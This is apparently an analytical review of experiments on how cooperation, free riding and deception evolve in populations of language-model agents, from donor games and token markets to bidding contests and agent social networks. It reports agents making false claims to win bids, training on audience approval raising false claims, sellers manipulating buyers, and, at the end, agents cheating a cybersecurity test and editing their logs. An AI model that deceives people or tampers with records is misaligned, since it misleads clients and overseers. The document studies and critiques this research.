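Keeping the richest agents favours free riders unless donors refuse to give to them. Suppose every donor gives half of what it has. An agent that donates in the first round and receives in the second has 25 units afterwards. An agent that gives nothing in the first round has 30 if its next partner still gives half, but only 10 if that partner sees its record and refuses.

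Vallinder and Hughes report that populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash populations did not do so reliably, and GPT-4o populations became less cooperative. The Claude agents developed increasingly intricate ways to punish free riders, some based on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful and more averse to risk. Populations of the same model also differed from run to run, which the researchers attribute to the strategies that happened to arise first.

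### Selection or biased rewriting

A population can also become more cooperative without selection if new agents tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. Suppose each newcomer gives away 5 percentage points more than the survivors do on average. Half of the agents are new in each generation, so the population average rises by 2.5 points per generation, or 22.5 points by the tenth generation, even if the experimenter picks the survivors at random. A model that tends to write more cautious strategies would produce a decline in the same way. The donor game had no control with randomly chosen survivors, so its trends may come partly or wholly from such a bias.

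Pilgrim and colleagues included this control in their arithmetic market. Both of their paying markets put strong pressure on the first agents. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units per wrong answer, so they needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. The first agents were right only 37 per cent of the time, so they lost an average of 215 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The other market charged 1 unit per token. The first agents there wrote about 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units per round, so they lasted about as long.

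Accuracy also rose in the control, from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting alone might account for about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines than in the control, at 94 against 67 per cent (p = 0.041).

The token market provides clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy fell to 10 per cent even though rewriting tended, if anything, to raise it. Agents that wrote out their working were usually more accurate, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore lowered accuracy by removing the working. One of the surviving prompts began "You are a silent calculator". The final agents still wrote about 160 tokens and lost 60 units per round on average, so the pressure to write less continued.

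The buyer in the token market paid for every answer, right or wrong, much as an unconditional cooperator helps every partner. Selection filled the market with agents that took payment and returned almost nothing useful. No agent had to intend this, and Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure deception.

### Imitation in small and large groups

People who choose agents can also imitate each other, as the simulated users do in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Willis and colleagues had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write 9,216 strategies as code, 512 for each combination of model, attitude ("Collective" or "Selfish") and game.

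The agents of 512 users played 20-round games in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. After every four games, users could copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. A small mutation rate kept every combination of model and attitude available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare normalised.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
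|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the pool doubles, so a contributor in a group of 4 gets back half of its contribution, while one in a group of 64 gets back 3 per cent. Free riding is therefore more profitable in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Some small groups contain only Collective agents, and their high payoffs can lead other users to copy them, even if Collective agents earn less than Selfish ones within mixed groups. If 90 per cent of users are Collective and groups form at random, 66 per cent of groups of 4 have no Selfish member, compared with about one in 850 groups of 64.

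Group selection can produce this effect in the public goods game because many of the strategies are conditional. Random grouping would not be enough if all agents ignored what others did, because Collective and Selfish agents would then have equally cooperative partners on average, and a contributor in a group of 4 would earn half a point less per round than a free rider. Gemini's Collective strategies, for example, came closest to a rule that contributes only if all three other members did so in the previous round. A free rider that joins three agents following this rule gets 2.5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5, whereas it would get 40 if it contributed in every round.

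The other two models' Collective strategies came closer to a rule that requires only one other contributor. Against three agents that follow this rule, a free rider gets 50 points, more than a contributor would. Conditional cooperation is harder in large groups because a strict rule lets one free rider end cooperation among all 64 members, while a lenient rule lets many free riders benefit. The players also see only how many members contributed, so they cannot single out a free rider for punishment.

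Willis and colleagues report that their results depended little on how many games each agent played per generation. This fits the explanation based on conditional strategies, because playing more games averages out the luck of grouping but does not remove the benefit of reciprocity.

The labels "Collective" and "Selfish" are a poor guide to behaviour. In this public goods game, normalised welfare equals the share of moves that are contributions. In groups of 4, agents contributed in 65 per cent of moves although only 40 per cent of users were Collective, so the Selfish agents must have contributed at least 42 per cent of the time. In groups of 64, agents contributed in 4 per cent of moves and 11 per cent of users were Collective, so even the Collective agents contributed at most about a third of the time. Agents with cooperative instructions remained after cooperation had almost disappeared,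 perhaps because they lost little once they had stopped contributing.

Small groups helped less in the collective risk game. Each member gains 2 points if at least half of the group contributes, and keeps an extra point if it does not contribute. Contributing is therefore worthwhile in a single round only if the member has more than a 50 per cent chance of deciding whether the group succeeds. If the other members contribute independently with the same probability, that chance never exceeds 44 per cent in a group of four, or about 10 per cent in a group of 64. Collective agents also contributed when enough others already did, which let Selfish agents free ride without endangering the group.

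These agents could not communicate, so the simulation does not concern deception. The experimenters also supplied selfishness as one of two attitudes, so the results show how far it spreads but not whether agents would become selfish by themselves.

### Cooperation in pairs and the effect of self-criticism

In two-player games, an agent can retaliate specifically against the partner that defected. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested such games with four models from three providers, extending a 2025 benchmark by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 agents then evolved through a Moran process until all 12 had the same attitude.

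The models wrote some strategies directly and produced others by criticising and rewriting a first draft. The table gives the share of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents. The last row gives the share expected if selection favoured no attitude.

| Model | Equal start, first draft | Equal start, rewritten | Aggressive majority, first draft | Aggressive majority, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
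| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 23% | 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 21% | 24% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 27% | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 4% | 22% | 28% |
| No selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Selection worked against aggressive agents in every case, even when they made up 8 of the 12 agents at the start. But self-criticism made aggressive agents more successful in all eight comparisons. The models rewrote these strategies before any games, so competition did not cause the change. With the first drafts, cooperative agents earned much more than aggressive ones, and rewriting narrowed this gap in all four models.

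Mistakes removed most of the cooperators' advantage. When agents made the opposite of their chosen move 10 per cent of the time and the population started with an aggressive majority, between 52 and 77 per cent of runs ended with only aggressive agents. Chance alone would give 67 per cent, so selection was weak in most cases. It favoured aggression in only three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

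Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the low welfare in groups of 64, but does not determine whether the selection method or the population size explains it. The number of players in each game may matter more. An agent can retaliate against one partner without harming anyone else, but withholding contributions to a public good harms the whole group. The two experiments also used different games and mostly different models, so comparing them cannot show which factor is responsible.

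Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, also found strong selection against selfishness. Their language-model agents hunted, gathered plants, shared food, fought and reproduced in a simulated prehistoric society. Over 20 runs in four settings, agents that cared about everyone and agents that cared only about other moral agents had the most stable survival, while selfish agents did badly, partly because selfish agents by definition did not feed their offspring, which start with very little health and usually need food from a parent.

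Neither of these experiments can show exploiters returning. Zúñiga Bolívar's runs stop once one attitude has taken over. In the prehistoric society, offspring always inherit their parents' moral type, so a type that dies out cannot come back.

### Deception after one self-revision

Ying and colleagues tested self-revision with six models in 50 bidding scenarios from different industries. In each, two bidders tried to persuade a client that did not know what the bidders could really deliver. GPT-4o played the client. The table gives the results when the instructions permitted deception.

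| Model | Win rate, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12%, 56% | 94%, 98% | 70%, 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 24% | 92%, 94% | 66%, 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0%, 30% | 94%, 96% | 64%, 70% |
| GPT-5 | 8%, 46% | 98%, 96% | 78%, 86% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 42% | 90%, 90% | 50%, 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6%, 46% | 94%, 98% | 72%, 82% |

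Models without explicit permission to deceive made false claims in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before revision and in 90 to 98 per cent after. The share of turns with a false claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. In Ying and colleagues' figures, the difference between agents with and without permission shrank after revision from between 14 and 26 points to between 8 and 16, although they write that it vanished.

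Deception was therefore common before the agents had learned anything from competition, and self-revision made it somewhat more frequent. Win rates increased much more, but the rates before revision are hard to interpret. The client was told to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100 per cent. They do in the contests with several turns, but in the single-turn contests, which supply the rates before revision, they add up to between 0 and 16 per cent. Either the client usually rejected both bidders or the published rates measure something else.

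Qwen's 56 per cent win rate after revision is not remarkable by itself, because an evenly matched bidder would win half of its contests if the client always chose a winner. The comparison may also mix the effect of revision with the effect of a longer debate, since the published self-revision procedure uses five-turn sessions and the "after" figures may come from them.

A smaller test with three models and ten scenarios compared neutral, honesty-guided and deception-guided revision. Kimi won 90 per cent of its contests after guidance towards deception, but Gemini won every contest after guidance towards honesty. The honesty-guided Gemini agents still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns.

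Ying and colleagues let agents revise their instructions in one scenario, then tested them in nine others to see whether the strategies still worked. Unrevised agents won 11 to 22 per cent of these contests. Gemini and Qwen agents guided towards deception won all of them, while the Qwen agent guided towards honesty won 67 per cent. The researchers conclude that deception transfers well and honesty is fragile. However, the honesty-guided Qwen agent won at least three times as often as unrevised agents, and it won in three fewer scenarios than the deception-guided one.

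### Testing the claim of evolutionary stability

Deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy only if a rare honest bidder in a population of deceivers does worse than the deceivers do against each other. Two equally good deceivers each win half of their contests, so the honest bidder would have to win less than half of its contests against deceivers.

The simulation, called the Bidding Arena, never included this contest. Even the agents guided towards honesty were still partly deceptive. Only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, and only once, so there was no population in which deception could become common. The honesty-guided Gemini agent's perfect record suggests that a less deceptive bidder can sometimes beat an opponent that is free to deceive. This result is not an invasion test either, because only the winner had revised its instructions.

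The rules also strongly favoured deception. In the published example, the developer who needs 21 days for a 14-day job competes with one who charges at least $6,500 for a job with a $5,000 budget. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client judges only what the bidders say and never sees the finished website, so a false promise has no later consequences. The guidance towards honesty included a warning that a lie would ruin an agent's reputation, but agents had no reputation in the game.

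Repeat business could reverse the advantage. Suppose a deceiver always wins the first contract, but the client then finds out and never hires it again. An honest bidder wins the first contract one time in five but keeps the client for ten contracts. Across all the clients they bid for, the honest bidder averages two contracts per client and the deceiver one. If the honest bidder kept each client it won for fewer than five contracts, the deceiver would do better.

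Reputation systems still leave some opportunities for exploitation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examines a simulated online market in which sellers were not instructed to manipulate buyers. A test of the sellers' intentions found manipulation in 43.4 per cent of cases (± 14.0) during the early rounds, before buyers' feedback reflected the sellers' behaviour. New sellers have no record, so this opportunity might keep recurring in a market where sellers can easily start again under a new name.

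### Training for audience approval

A developer can retrain a model on whatever succeeds instead of rewriting an agent's instructions. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

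Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against their sources for false or harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found false claims, for models trained only on preferred messages and for models also trained on the audience's thoughts.

| Model and task | Before training | Preferred messages | Preferred messages and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
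| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False claims became more frequent in five of the six combinations, although the prompts told the models to remain truthful. The number of Qwen's sales pitches with false claims rose by 57 per cent, but only from about 9 to 15 among 1,024 products, which could be due to chance. The increase in its social media posts with false claims, from about 17 to as many as 49, is much less likely to be.

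The link between deception and success is weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. They report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but from different versions of the training. For elections, they pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Training on preferred sales pitches improved Qwen's success by only 0.08 percentage points but produced the largest relative rise in false sales claims. After training, Llama's social media posts were more popular and less often false.

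Audiences may reward a style that tends to come with false claims. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share of a rare kind of message in the training data, but Qwen's rate of false social media posts rose by a factor of 2.4 after training only on preferred messages. Unless this result is due to chance, the model must have learned something more general, such as a preference for dramatic details, and then invented such details itself. Selection in the token market had a similar indirect effect on accuracy.

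People also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports using the simulated audience to measure appeal, but it does not show that the false claims made the pitches more persuasive. Audiences in the experiment also had no chance to discover a false claim and stop trusting its author.

### Agents in real markets and social networks

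There is no known measured case of deception spreading or returning among agents in real markets and social networks, but there is some evidence of the conditions that would favour it.

*AI Vs AI In The Marketplace* describes Project Deal, a one-week experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic. Each agent had a budget of $100 and negotiated without human help. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Parallel versions of the market used stronger and weaker models, and the stronger models sold identical items for higher prices. This payoff gap does not establish that any agent lied or exploited a cooperative partner, since a better negotiator can get a higher price honestly.

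Participants often did not notice how well their agent had done, whereas the simulated users of Willis and colleagues could see who earned more and copy them. If real users cannot tell how well agents do, imitation would do little to spread exploitative agents, but it would not remove them either. A company that runs many agents and compares their earnings could still select the more profitable ones.

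Longer experiments on agent markets still rely on simulation. *BazaarBench* (2026) follows agents that trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. In its basic markets, agents made conflicting commitments and confirmed transactions without the required evidence. An agent that promises the same bicycle to two buyers may be deceiving one of them or may have lost track of its earlier promise.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, offers a much larger population. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them against others. Deceptive posts could therefore become more common if they earned approval, or less common if communities punished them. The study covers motivation, norms, incentives and emotion, but does not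 test either possibility.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) examines manipulation and risk on such networks more directly, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studies which threats between agents are most effective. The second paper also argues that much of the apparent social life on Moltbook is an illusion, because the agents write social-looking posts but interact little with each other. If so, manipulative posts may be common without benefiting their authors.

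Human control also makes the evidence harder to interpret. People cannot post on Moltbook directly, but they can tell their agents what to post. A wave of deceptive posts might come from agents that have learned what earns approval, or from a few owners who changed their agents' instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from behaviour that emerges among the agents.

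Dishonest conduct can also spread quickly among agents outside such networks. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined a plan to cheat on a cybersecurity test and afterwards tried to edit their activity logs. However, these agents were working together, not exploiting one another.
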